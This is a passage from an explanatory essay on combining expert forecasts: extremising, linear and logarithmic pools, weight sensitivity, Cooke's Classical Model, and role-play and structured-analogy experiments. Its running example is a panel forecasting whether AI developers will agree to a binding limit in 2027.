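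The right factor for AI developers is much less clear. *Aggregating forecasts* reports that the best value in Satopää and colleagues' data lay between 1.16 and 3.92. Those two factors would turn the 13.1% in the example into 10% and 0.06%, and the lower figure is far below any of the five experts' estimates. Baron and colleagues also mention later cases in which the best factor was below 1, presumably because the forecasters had been much too extreme.

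Extremising is a mistake when the experts rely on the same sources. Dietrich and List give the example of climate experts who all put the chance of some event at 90%. If each has separate evidence for a high figure, the group should be more than 90% confident. If they all used the same evidence, the answer should stay at 90%. Forecasters of AI developers are probably closer to the second case, since they read the same company statements and the same reports of talks. Suppose all five experts had said 10% after reading one leaked memo. Extremising by a factor of 1.5 would turn that into 3.6%, although nobody on the panel knew anything the others didn't.

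Panellists share evidence when they discuss a question, so organisers who use the IDEA protocol have less reason to extremise second-round answers than first-round ones. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* offers a formal model for sources that overlap only partly, but the result is quite sensitive to the amount of dependence. Organisers of a panel about AI developers would have to guess that amount.

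Extremising can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. The usual formula moves it away from 50%, which makes sense only if the experts would start at 50% without evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who have independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. If they started from 50%, each has found evidence against the event, and their combined forecast should be 10%. If they started from 10%, each has found evidence for it, and their combined forecast should be 50%. Satopää and Ungar accordingly define extremising as a move away from the "marginal mean", the average forecast before any evidence comes in.

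For the binding agreement, the year in which the count begins determines whether extremising raises or lowers the panel's forecast of 13.1%. Laplace's rule gave a starting chance of about 8% if the count begins in 2016, and about 17% if it begins in 2023. Multiplying the distance between the starting chance and the panel's forecast by 1.5, in log-odds, raises the forecast to about 17% if the starting chance is 8%, and lowers it to about 11.5% if the starting chance is 17%.

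The multiplicative pool, which Dietrich and List recommend when all the evidence is private, goes further still. If the experts share starting odds *o*₀, it multiplies those odds by the full amount that each expert has moved away from them:

pooled odds = *o*₀ × (*o*₁/*o*₀) × (*o*₂/*o*₀) × … × (*o*ₙ/*o*₀)

For the five experts, this gives about 61% from a starting point of 8%, and under 5% from a starting point of 17%. Neither figure is believable for experts who read the same news. Organisers should publish the pooled forecast without extremising it, unless they have a factor that worked on similar questions. They should report any extremised version as a separate figure and state its factor and starting point.

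### How much the weights matter

Organisers may want to give some experts more weight, for instance those who did well on seed questions. A critic could then object that the organisers chose the weights to get the answer they wanted. The organisers can respond by calculating how far the weights could have changed the result.

Suppose the organisers take an amount of weight *d* from expert *i* and give it to expert *j*. Only two terms of the linear pool change, and the difference between the new pool and the old one is:

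(*wᵢ* − *d*)*pᵢ* + (*wⱼ* + *d*)*pⱼ* − *wᵢpᵢ* − *wⱼpⱼ* = *d*(*pⱼ* − *pᵢ*)

Moving 0.1 of the weight from the expert at 2% to the one at 60% raises the linear pool by 0.1 × 58, or 5.8 percentage points. Moving the same weight from the expert at 5% to the one at 2% lowers it by only 0.3 points. Debating which of two experts is better is therefore worthwhile only if their forecasts differ. The logarithmic pool works the same way, but with differences in log-odds. Moving 0.1 of the weight from the expert at 2% to the one at 60% adds 0.43 to the pooled log-odds, which raises the forecast from 13.1% to 18.8%.

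If the organisers give the expert at 60% double weight, that expert has 2/6 of the total and the other four have 1/6 each. The linear pool is then (2 × 60 + 30 + 10 + 5 + 2)/6, or 27.8%, a rise of 6.4 points. The logarithmic pool rises to 18.1%.

A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest numbers in it, whether those numbers are probabilities or log-odds. For a single yes-or-no question, then, no choice of weights can take either pool below 2% or above 60%, the lowest and highest of the five experts' answers. If all five had answered between 8% and 12%, the choice of weights would make little difference.

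A planner can also check how much weight would have to move between experts to change the decision. The linear pool of 21.4% falls below the 20% threshold if just 0.024 of the weight moves from the expert at 60% to the one at 2%. The ministry should not rely on a result that fragile. To raise the logarithmic pool to 20%, about 0.12 would have to move from the expert at 2% to the one at 60%, which is more than half of one expert's share.

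Leave-one-out checks are even simpler. The organisers remove each expert in turn, share the weight equally among the rest and recalculate.

| Expert removed | Median | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 21.4% | 13.1% |
| 2% | 20% | 26.3% | 19.8% |
| 5% | 20% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| 10% | 17.5% | 24.3% | 13.9% |
| 30% | 7.5% | 19.3% | 10.4% |
| 60% | 7.5% | 11.8% | 7.8% |

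The linear pool depends most on the expert at 60%, whose removal nearly halves it. The logarithmic pool depends most on the expert at 2%, although removing the one at 60% also lowers it a lot. Despite its reputation for stability, the median doubles or drops by a quarter depending on who leaves, because the middle answers are far apart. It would usually move less on a larger panel. Organisers can use this check to decide whose reasons to examine first, but not to tell whether that person is wrong.

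The organisers can also draw weights at random thousands of times and look at the spread of results. This shows what happens when several weights change together, which removing one expert at a time can't. A fair draw is like cutting a stick at four random points and using the lengths of the five pieces as the weights. In the example, 90% of draws put the linear pool between about 9% and 38%, and the logarithmic pool between about 5% and 30%. These ranges describe only uncertainty about the weights, so they wouldn't reveal whether all five experts were wrong in the same direction.

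Random draws may exaggerate the problem because some of them give one person most of the weight. If the organisers are confident that every expert deserves between half and double some standard weight, the linear pool must lie between about 11% and 36%. The same methods work for any average whose weights are chosen by judgement, including weights on reference classes.

Weights that are only roughly right can still work well. *Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) considers five experts who vote independently on a yes-or-no question and are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. With equal weights, the majority is right 82% of the time. The best possible weights raise this to 90%. If a judge who is right only 60% of the time weights the experts by how often they would agree with the judge, the weighted vote is right 89.8% of the time. The example assumes that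 the experts' errors are independent and that the experts differ in skill. Organisers of a panel on AI developers may not know whether either assumption holds.

### When the average is a number nobody believes

None of the five experts gave a probability within eight points of the linear pool of 21.4%. Similarly, nobody on the earlier panel of nine, split between 2% and 40%, believed its average of 19%. The linear pool is still a fair betting price if the planner has no idea which expert is right and must decide today. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that expected costs and benefits depend on probabilities, not log-odds, so a planner should take seriously the possibility that the expert with the higher figure has good reasons for it.

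The average does not show how the experts were split. If all nine had said 19%, the pooled forecast would have been the same, but the ministry would have had no vote in Congress to watch for and no reason to prepare for a jump to 40%.

One way to keep this information is to report a range instead of a single probability. Under rules that Elkin and Pettigrew discuss, the five experts' opinion would be "between 2% and 60%". They interpret this to mean that the group would pay at most 2 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the agreement comes into force, and would sell one for no less than 60 cents. No expert would then consider the group's trade a bad bet, as some would if it traded at 21.4 cents. But the range gives no guidance to a ministry whose threshold is 20%. It also never narrows when more experts join, because a new answer either falls inside the range or widens it. A panel of fifty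 will usually include someone near zero and someone above a half, so its range will be wide even if the other 48 all say 10%.

Organisers can avoid this by publishing every answer anonymously, next to the median and both pools. Five answers fit on one line, and fifty fit in a small chart. The planner can then see whether a pooled 13% comes from answers clustered around 13% or from two groups with very different estimates, and can ask what each group expects to happen first.

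## Weighting experts by their tested accuracy

If a panel splits into two groups with very different estimates, a planner will want to know which group to trust more. In the reef study, experience and reputation were poor guides to accuracy. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts instead. In his method, the Classical Model, experts answer both the study's own questions and seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. A formula that everyone accepts in advance then turns their results on the seed questions into performance weights. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists applications to nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

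### From seed questions to weights

Cooke built the model for quantities, such as a date or a sum of money. For each one, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The expert should believe that the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below these numbers. Suppose a seed question asks how many days of 2027 will pass before OpenAI releases its next flagship model, and an expert answers 20, 60 and 150. The expert is assigning a 5% chance to the first 20 days, 45% to days 20 to 60, 45% to days 60 to 150, and 5% to anything later.

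One answer can't show whether those percentages are right, but a set of answers can. Over ten seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should find, on average, 0.5 of the true values in the lowest range, 4.5 in each of the middle two and 0.5 in the highest. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how to measure the gap between the actual counts *n* and these expected counts *e*. Written in terms of counts, the formula is:

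*D* = 2 × [*n*₁ ln(*n*₁/*e*₁) + *n*₂ ln(*n*₂/*e*₂) + *n*₃ ln(*n*₃/*e*₃) + *n*₄ ln(*n*₄/*e*₄)]

An empty range adds nothing to the sum. The expert's statistical accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which roughly describes how *D* varies for such an expert.

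If the true values fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across the four ranges, *D* is 2 × [2 × 1 ln(1/0.5) + 2 × 4 ln(4/4.5)], or 0.89. A well-calibrated expert would get a *D* at least that large 83% of the time by chance, so the score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, might get 3, 2, 2, 3. Then *D* is 2 × [2 × 3 ln(3/0.5) + 2 × 2 ln(2/4.5)], or 15.0, and the score is about 0.002.

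Experts could avoid most misses by giving absurdly wide ranges, so they also receive an information score. For each question, the organisers take the span from the lowest to the highest number that anyone on the panel gave, stretch it if necessary to include the true value, and usually add 10% at each end. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the fractions of this span that the expert's four ranges cover, the score is:

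*I* = 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₄)

Someone who spreads the probability evenly over the span scores zero. On a span from 0 to 100, answers of 30, 50 and 70 score about 0.55, and answers of 5, 15 and 25 score about 1.2. The organisers average the scores over all the seed questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy *A* times information *I*, provided that *A* reaches a cut-off α:

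*w* = *A* × *I* / (the sum of *A* × *I* over all experts with *A* ≥ α)

Experts below the cut-off get no weight. With a cut-off, experts can maximise their long-run expected score only by stating what they believe. The theory doesn't say how high the cut-off should be, but *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) describes three ways to choose it. Organisers can use a conventional level such as 0.05, or set it so low that everyone counts. They can also try every level and keep the one whose combined forecast scores best on the seed questions, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Organisers then use the weights to combine the experts' distributions for the study's own questions in a linear pool.

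### Why the weights are so unequal

Suppose the expert with counts of 1, 4, 4, 1 gave wide ranges and has an information score of 0.55, while the one with 3, 2, 2, 3 gave narrow ranges and scored 1.2. Multiplying each expert's information score by their statistical accuracy gives about 0.46 and 0.002, so the first expert gets more than 99% of the weight. Cooke intended this, because a narrow range in the wrong place is misleading. Information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, but statistical accuracy can differ by several powers of ten.

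This is because the chance of a gap shrinks almost exponentially as the gap grows. The table compares five experts who have the same information score, with no cut-off.

| True values in the four ranges | Misses (below the 5th or above the 95th percentile) | Statistical accuracy | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.83 | 66% |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 25% |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 8% |
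| 3, 2, 3, 2 | 5 | 0.014 | 1% |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.0018 | 0.1% |

Each extra miss divides the score by between about 2.6 and 8, so a single seed question can reverse the ranking. Suppose the panel has only the first two experts in the table. On the question about OpenAI's release, the first answered 10, 25 and 50 days and the second answered 40, 55 and 90. If the release comes on day 30, only the second expert misses, and the weights are 73% and 27%. If it comes on day 60, only the first misses, and the weights are 27% and 73%.

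Ten questions are too few to measure skill precisely enough to justify such swings. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) simulated a perfectly calibrated expert and a badly overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contained the true value only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert had a 14% chance of getting the higher score with ten seed questions, and a 24% chance with five.

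The scoring can also penalise experts for getting medians exactly right. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical 5th and 95th percentiles on ten questions. The one who got four medians exactly right scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because a true value equal to the median counts towards the range between the 5th percentile and the median, which upsets the balance between ranges. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts should not read much into the difference between two scores if both are above 0.05. But the weights are proportional to the scores, so a difference that means little can still give one expert twice the influence of another.

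### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 professional studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015. The panels had 4 to 21 experts and answered 7 to 17 seed questions. Performance weights produced a better combined score (accuracy times information) than equal weights in all but one study. This comparison favours performance weights because it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to evaluate the result.

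For a harder test, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of a study's seed questions and scored the combined forecast on the other 20%. They repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of 26 or more wins would be 0.001. But the typical advantage of performance weights fell from a factor of about 3.4 to about 1.4. When Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, performance weights won in 42.

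Performance weights win these comparisons because they produce narrower ranges. On the questions held back for testing, their forecasts had an average statistical accuracy of 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5, so neither did badly. A planner who can't act on a very wide range has reason to prefer performance weights, but one whose main fear is an outcome outside the forecast range has little reason to do so.

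Performance weights also seem to improve single best estimates, though by less. Cooke and colleagues used the average of the experts' medians, a common shortcut, as their benchmark. Pooling the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result cut the typical error to 68% of the benchmark's, and performance weights cut it to 61%. Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling full distributions, which requires no seed questions. The true gap between equal and performance weights may be smaller, because the comparison used the same questions that had set the weights.

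The dispute over the method began in 2008, when the decision analyst Robert Clemen tested whether performance weights work on questions other than those used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then ran the same kind of test and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they expanded the set to 40.

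Cooke replied that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Both experts fit the data equally well, so they get equal weights and the pooled chance of tails is 50%. If an analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the expert who expected heads, whose weight rises to 80%. The analyst then predicts the missing tail using a pooled chance of only 32%. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the test always shifts weight towards whoever did worst on the missing question. Over ten tosses, the performance-weighted forecast gives the observed results a probability about 100 times lower than it should.

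The objection is sound, and it makes the disappointing results of these tests much less damaging. But the bias is large only because a single question can change the weights so much, which is also a weakness. In a study of how radioactive material disperses in the air, one expert's weight could be anywhere from 41% to 100%, depending on which one of the 23 seed questions was removed. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, seven of the experts could each get all the weight or none of it, depending on which 13 questions set the weights. Cooke and colleagues accept that tests of this kind support the method in general but not the particular weights in any one study.

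Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in skill. If scores depend only on luck, it shouldn't matter which expert gave which answer. So they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel members, 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. By chance alone, about two or three of the real panels would have had an average statistical accuracy in the top 5% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Differences between experts are therefore real in most panels, although they estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth. The test can't show whether the same people would also do better on a different kind of question.

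The choice of questions may matter even more than the choice of experts. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, looked at where the true values fell within the experts' distributions. In the ice-sheet study, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where they fell, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. On some questions nearly everyone guessed too low, and weighting the experts differently cannot correct an error that they all share.

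In a smaller test, *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, by Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, applied the Classical Model to the reef panel's final answers. Only 23 of the 58 participants reached a statistical accuracy of 0.05. The median group's combined score was 0.41 with equal weights and between 0.50 and 0.60 with the two versions of performance weights that choose the best cut-off. Statistical accuracy was the same, so the whole gain again came from narrower ranges. In some groups, the weighted best estimates were less accurate than those of the median individual. Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and stress that it is not guaranteed elsewhere. They used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to test them.

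Few of the studies concern politics, and those that appear political have conflicting results. In one of the 58 studies on Cooke's list, labelled "PoliticalViolence", with 16 experts and 21 seed questions, equal weights had about twice the combined score of performance weights (0.46 against 0.23). In another, labelled "GeoPol", with 8 experts and 18 seed questions, performance weights scored higher (0.49 against 0.11). A panel on AI developers probably has more in common with these two than with the studies of ice sheets or food poisoning, so organisers can't assume that the overall record applies.

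### An agreement is a yes-or-no event

The question about a binding limit in 2027 is a yes-or-no question, so experts answer it with a probability, not with 5th and 95th percentiles. Hanea and Nane say that seed questions should have exactly the same format as the target questions, and that a study should not mix quantities with yes-or-no events. They cite research in which experts who were good at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Following this advice, organisers would not test the panel on quantities and then apply the weights to its probabilities for the agreement.

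The mistake could greatly distort the forecast. The five experts gave 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60% for the binding limit, and the linear pool with equal weights was 21.4%. If their seed results match the five rows of the table above, with the expert at 2% doing best and the one at 60% worst, the pool falls to 3.8%. If the order is reversed, it rises to 48%. The experts' beliefs about the agreement are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from their results on other questions.

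Cooke proposed a version for yes-or-no events, but organisers have hardly ever used it. Hanea and Nane (2019) explain the difficulty in *Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*. Experts sort events into bins, for example ten bins centred on 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and the analyst compares each bin's percentage with how often its events happen. One rule of thumb requires enough questions in each bin for at least four events to happen and four not to, on average. That takes 80 questions for the 5% bin alone and 288 for all ten, which is more seed questions about AI companies than any panel of busy people will answer.

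Hanea and Nane propose a score that needs fewer questions. It compares the number of events that happened with the number the expert's probabilities implied. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out. An expert who gave 95% to ten events that didn't happen and 5% to ten that did would have expected ten events in total. Since ten happened, the expert would get a top score despite being wrong about all twenty.

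The Brier score is the obvious alternative, since it works on single events. Cooke objects to using it for weights, and gives the example of two forecasters who each estimate the chance of rain on 1,000 days. Both say 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with a forecast below 50%, and on 99% of the rest. Nane and Cooke calculate that the second forecaster, despite being badly calibrated, has a much better Brier score (about 0.09 against 0.17 on the scale used here).

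Whether that is a fault depends on the decision. The second forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones almost perfectly, so anyone who carries an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% would be right to prefer that person. A ministry that starts training inspectors when the forecast probability of a binding limit reaches 20% would be wrong to prefer an expert who forecasts the same way, because the second forecaster says 25%, 35% or 45% on hundreds of days when rain is very unlikely. Organisers who weight by Brier scores should therefore also check how often events happened when each expert gave a low probability, because most forecasts of a binding limit are low.

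More elaborate formulas may not improve accuracy much. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared many ways of combining predictions on three datasets. Most of these methods were more accurate than the simple average and the median, but they differed little from one another.

### Seed questions about AI developers

Good seed questions are hard to write. Hanea and Nane rank predictions about the subject itself as the best kind and past facts from a neighbouring subject as a last resort. But even for the closely monitored Great Barrier Reef, Hemming and colleagues struggled to find future events whose outcomes they could learn within three to six months. Seed questions should call for judgement instead of memory, and experts should not be able to look up the answers. An older guideline suggests eight to ten questions,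 but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a study with up to 35 target questions.

AI companies make news so often that this should be less of a problem. A panel that met in January 2027 could forecast the following events, and the organisers could check all the outcomes by 1 July. "The five" are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

| Seed question | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Will OpenAI release a new flagship model to the public before 1 April? | Its employees may already know |
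| Will the standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have launched by 1 April? | The companies have published a target date, so experts may all give similar answers |
| Will at least three signatories of the White House accord have named their outside auditors by 1 July? | Companies may appoint auditors without naming them |
| Will at least two of the five publish a joint statement before 1 July that supports a specific bill? | A statement costs much less than a limit |
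| Will any of the five loosen a published safety commitment before 1 July and cite a rival's progress? | Judges may disagree about what counts |
| Will a committee of Congress approve antitrust protection for safety coordination before 1 July? | It tests knowledge of Congress more than of the companies |
| Will any of the five publicly halt training of its most capable models for at least a week before 1 July? | A pause by one company isn't cooperation |

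If the panel also has to forecast quantities, such as the number of days on which developers halt training, it needs separate seed questions that ask for percentiles. Organisers could ask how much OpenAI will report spending on lobbying in the first quarter, or how many new models the five will release by 1 July. A release date works less well, because a model not released by the deadline has no date to score. The number of joint statements is also a poor choice. Hemming and colleagues advise against counts that are often zero, because an expert can't sensibly give a 5th percentile below zero, so a true value of zero tends to count as a miss.

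Questions about release dates are a problem if some of the experts work for AI developers. An OpenAI employee who knows the company's schedule could get a high weight without any skill at forecasting, and might break a confidentiality agreement by answering. The organisers could excuse employees from questions about their own company, but the standard software for the Classical Model scores every expert as if they had answered only as many questions as the person who answered the fewest. Excusing one employee from four of 15 questions would therefore mean scoring everyone as if they had answered 11, which would make the test less able to distinguish between experts.

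Seed questions about AI companies also tend to have linked answers, but the statistical accuracy score assumes they are independent. Suppose a panel forecasts ten release dates, and a security incident then leads the government to delay several models at once. For one expert, four dates slip from the middle ranges to beyond the 95th percentile, which changes the count from 1, 4, 4, 1 to 1, 2, 2, 5 and lowers the score from 0.83 to about 0.0005. The formula counts the expert's failure to foresee one event as four separate failures. Organisers can reduce this risk by mixing questions about releases, legislation and joint projects, and by asking only one or two questions that depend on the same company.

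### Would the skill carry over?

Performance weights help to forecast the binding limit only if experts who do well on the test questions are also better at forecasting an agreement. Some skills plausibly carry over. An expert who regularly gives a 90% probability to events that don't happen is probably overconfident about agreements too, and one who follows the companies closely will notice sooner when talks become serious.

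Other skills probably don't transfer. Someone can forecast release dates well by assuming that each company will keep to its usual schedule, but this doesn't help with an event that has never happened. How likely three companies are to launch a standards body they have already planned is weak evidence of whether they would accept a cap on training, which could lose them customers. The seed questions also cover a few months, while an agreement may be years away. By then the companies may have new leaders, and a different government may be setting the rules.

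Seed questions about rare events are more like the target question, but a short test made up of them would usually give more weight to experts who dismiss unlikely events. Suppose ten independent events each have a 5% chance of happening. There is a 60% chance that none of them happens, and in that case an expert who said 1% every time gets a better Brier score than one who correctly said 5%. An expert who said zero does better still. Weighting experts by these scores would usually lower the forecast for a binding limit, whether or not they are right to dismiss it. It would take a few hundred rare events to correct this.

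Skill is most likely to carry over to parts of the forecast that resemble the seed questions. The earlier example had three parts: the chance that Washington gives legal cover, and the chances of an agreement with and without it. Questions about committee votes and agency guidance are reasonable tests for the first part, so organisers could use performance weights there if they have enough of these questions. Nothing that will happen in the next six months closely resembles the other two parts, so equal weights are easier to defend for them.

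Organisers who still want tested accuracy to influence the whole forecast can limit its effect. In *Shrinking the Variance in Experts’ “Classical” Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation*, Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues look for a way to make the Classical Model's weights less variable. A crude method is to average each expert's performance weight with an equal share. For the five experts, the forecast would then be 12.6% if the expert at 2% did best on the seed questions and 34.6% if the expert at 60% did, instead of 3.8% and 48%. These two forecasts still fall on either side of the ministry's 20% threshold, so the organisers should also publish the equal-weight forecast of 21.4% and every expert's answers to the seed questions.

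## Experiments on predicting what rivals will do

Researchers can't use seed questions to test how well an expert predicts binding agreements between AI developers, because there has never been such an agreement. But they can use the many disputes in other fields that are already over. They can describe a dispute to people who don't know how it ended, ask what the parties decided, and compare the answers with what happened.

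### Acting out a dispute

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested three ways of predicting rivals' decisions in six real conflicts. The conflicts included a sit-in by artists who wanted money from their government, a threatened strike by American football players, and a nurses' pay dispute. For each conflict, participants chose from a fixed list of possible decisions.

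Some participants, mostly students, read the description and used their own judgement. Others were experts in game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose when the result also depends on others' choices. Green wrote to 558 game theorists, and 21 made predictions.

A third set of participants, again mostly students, acted out the disputes. Each person read a description of one role, then the facts of the case, and then met the people playing the other roles. In the nurses' dispute, two managers and two union negotiators tried to reach a deal, and had to accept a mediator if they hadn't settled within 30 minutes. The group's decision counted as its forecast.

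Choosing at random would have been right 27% of the time. Unaided judgement was right 28% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the role-playing groups 64%.

The game theorists beat unaided judgement only because of one case, about a drug company whose interests clashed with those of its customers. They predicted it correctly 84% of the time, against 34% for unaided judgement. But the company's board made that decision without negotiating with anyone. When Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, left the case out, the game theorists' accuracy fell to 28%, almost level with unaided judgement at 27%, while the role-playing groups' accuracy fell only from 64% to 61%. Leaving out each of the other five conflicts in turn never brought the role-players below 56%. Armstrong suggested calling role playing "simulated interaction", since it seems to work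 when the parties have to deal with each other.

Imagining the other side's position is apparently not enough to predict what it will do. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites a later study in which both experts and novices predicted badly when researchers told them to think from the other person's point of view. A forecaster working alone has to guess how each side will react to every offer, whereas people in a role-play make the offers and react to them.

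### The critics and a second test

Several commentators suggested that game theory might suit some types of conflict better than others. To test this, Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, looked for the types of conflict that game theorists had tried to predict. Green then added three cases of those types: an employee's grievance over pay, a hostile bid for a telephone company, and a 1975 dispute in which Iraq and Syria nearly went to war over water from the Euphrates. Without the drug company case, there were eight conflicts in total.

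Game theorists were right 31% of the time, the same as students using unaided judgement. (An earlier version, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), put the students at 32%.) Simulated interaction, in which novices role-played the conflicts, was right 62% of the time and beat the game theorists on all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about once in 256 tries. Green and Armstrong also asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts what to expect, and their median answers put game theorists ahead, at 50% to the novices' 40%.

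The critics had a point about types of conflict, since game theorists were right 75% of the time about the Euphrates conflict and never about the telephone company one. They did better on the three new cases (39%) than on the five old ones (26%). But nobody has shown how to tell in advance which conflicts game theorists will predict well, so planners can't yet use the difference.

It's also unclear how much game theory the experts used. Green accepts that there is no evidence they built formal models, so the experiments tested game theorists' judgement rather than game theory. In the 2002 study, students rated the experts' explanations for signs of game-theory knowledge. Predictions whose explanations were rated higher were right 48% of the time, against 33% for the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

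Some reviewers complained that the study had too few participants. Armstrong replied that between five and 20 experts are enough to predict other people's behaviour. That is a fair answer about participants, but the number of conflicts matters more, and the study used only eight. Green (2002) replied to the published commentaries in *Embroiled in a conflict*, arguing that none of the objections weakened the case for preferring role-playing and inviting supporters of game theory to repeat the research.

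The main studies come from a small circle of researchers, so an independent replication would be valuable. Armstrong and colleagues had collected about three-quarters of the role-play forecasts in the 2002 paper. Armstrong also discloses having told Green, with the journal editor's permission, that the paper would be accepted as long as Green responded reasonably to the reviewers, which made peer review a weaker check than usual. These problems can't easily explain a gap as wide as that between 31% and 62%, but the exact size of role-play's advantage is uncertain.

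### Forecasting from similar cases

Asking experts which past cases a dispute resembles takes fewer people than role-playing. People do this anyway, but they tend to stop at the first case that supports what they already think. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was helping to write a school curriculum. His team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member about similar teams and learned that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. The project took eight years. The expert had known about those teams but hadn't used that knowledge until asked.

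Structured analogies is a fixed procedure for getting at such knowledge:

1. The organiser writes a short, neutral description of the dispute, with a list of possible outcomes.
2. The organiser recruits experts who are likely to know of similar cases, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, without yet worrying about how similar they are.
4. The expert notes the main similarities and differences, rates each case from 0 to 10 for similarity, and says which outcome on the list is closest to what happened in that case.
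5. The organiser derives the forecast by a rule chosen in advance. Green and Armstrong took the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

The expert doesn't make the final forecast, because people often ignore their own evidence. In 22 cases, experts filled in the form and then made a prediction that their own analogies did not support. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, whereas applying the rule to the same analogies would have given the right forecast 45% of the time.

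Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on the same eight conflicts. Experts who used the method were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for those who used unaided judgement. The table compares the method's percentage of correct forecasts with Green's earlier results.

| Conflict | Random choice | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Experts' structured analogies | Simulated interaction |
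|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' sit-in | 17 | 5 | 6 | 27 | 29 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 57 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 50 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Steel plant investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 38 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 36 | 60 |
| Euphrates water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
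| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 46 | 62 |

The best forecasts came from experts who could think of at least two analogies and who had direct experience of the most similar one, or were close to someone who did. Their forecasts were right 60% of the time, against 39% for the others. The 60% is based on only 23 forecasts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. These experts may also have been better forecasters to begin with. Experts who thought of only one analogy were right 38% of the time, barely better than unaided judgement.

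Conflict specialists with five or more years of experience did slightly worse than those with less. Discussing the problem with colleagues made no clear difference, so organisers can send out the forms separately and save the cost of a meeting.

Accuracy also depends on the rule for deriving a forecast from an expert's analogies. Green and Armstrong tried four other rules, which used all of an expert's analogies instead of only the closest. Accuracy fell to 39% or 40%, which removed about half of the method's advantage over unaided judgement. They had chosen their rule before testing it, so they did not pick it for its results, but a different rule might do better on another set of conflicts.

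### An analogy table for AI developers

For the question about a binding limit in 2027, the organiser could offer three outcomes:

- **A:** a binding limit comes into force.
- **B:** developers make new joint commitments, but without a binding limit.
- **C:** developers make no new joint commitments.

One expert's form might look like this. The cases are real, but the choice of cases and the ratings are only illustrations.

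| Past case | Main similarity | Main difference | Rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear operators set up a joint safety body after the Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | One company's accident could harm the whole industry | The operators weren't racing to build ever more powerful reactors | 6 | B |
| Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments, 1974 | Researchers were worried about their own technology | Academics had much less money at stake | 5 | B |
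| Five naval powers agreed to cap their battleships, 1922 | A few rivals were in a costly race | The parties were governments, and battleships are easy to count | 4 | A |
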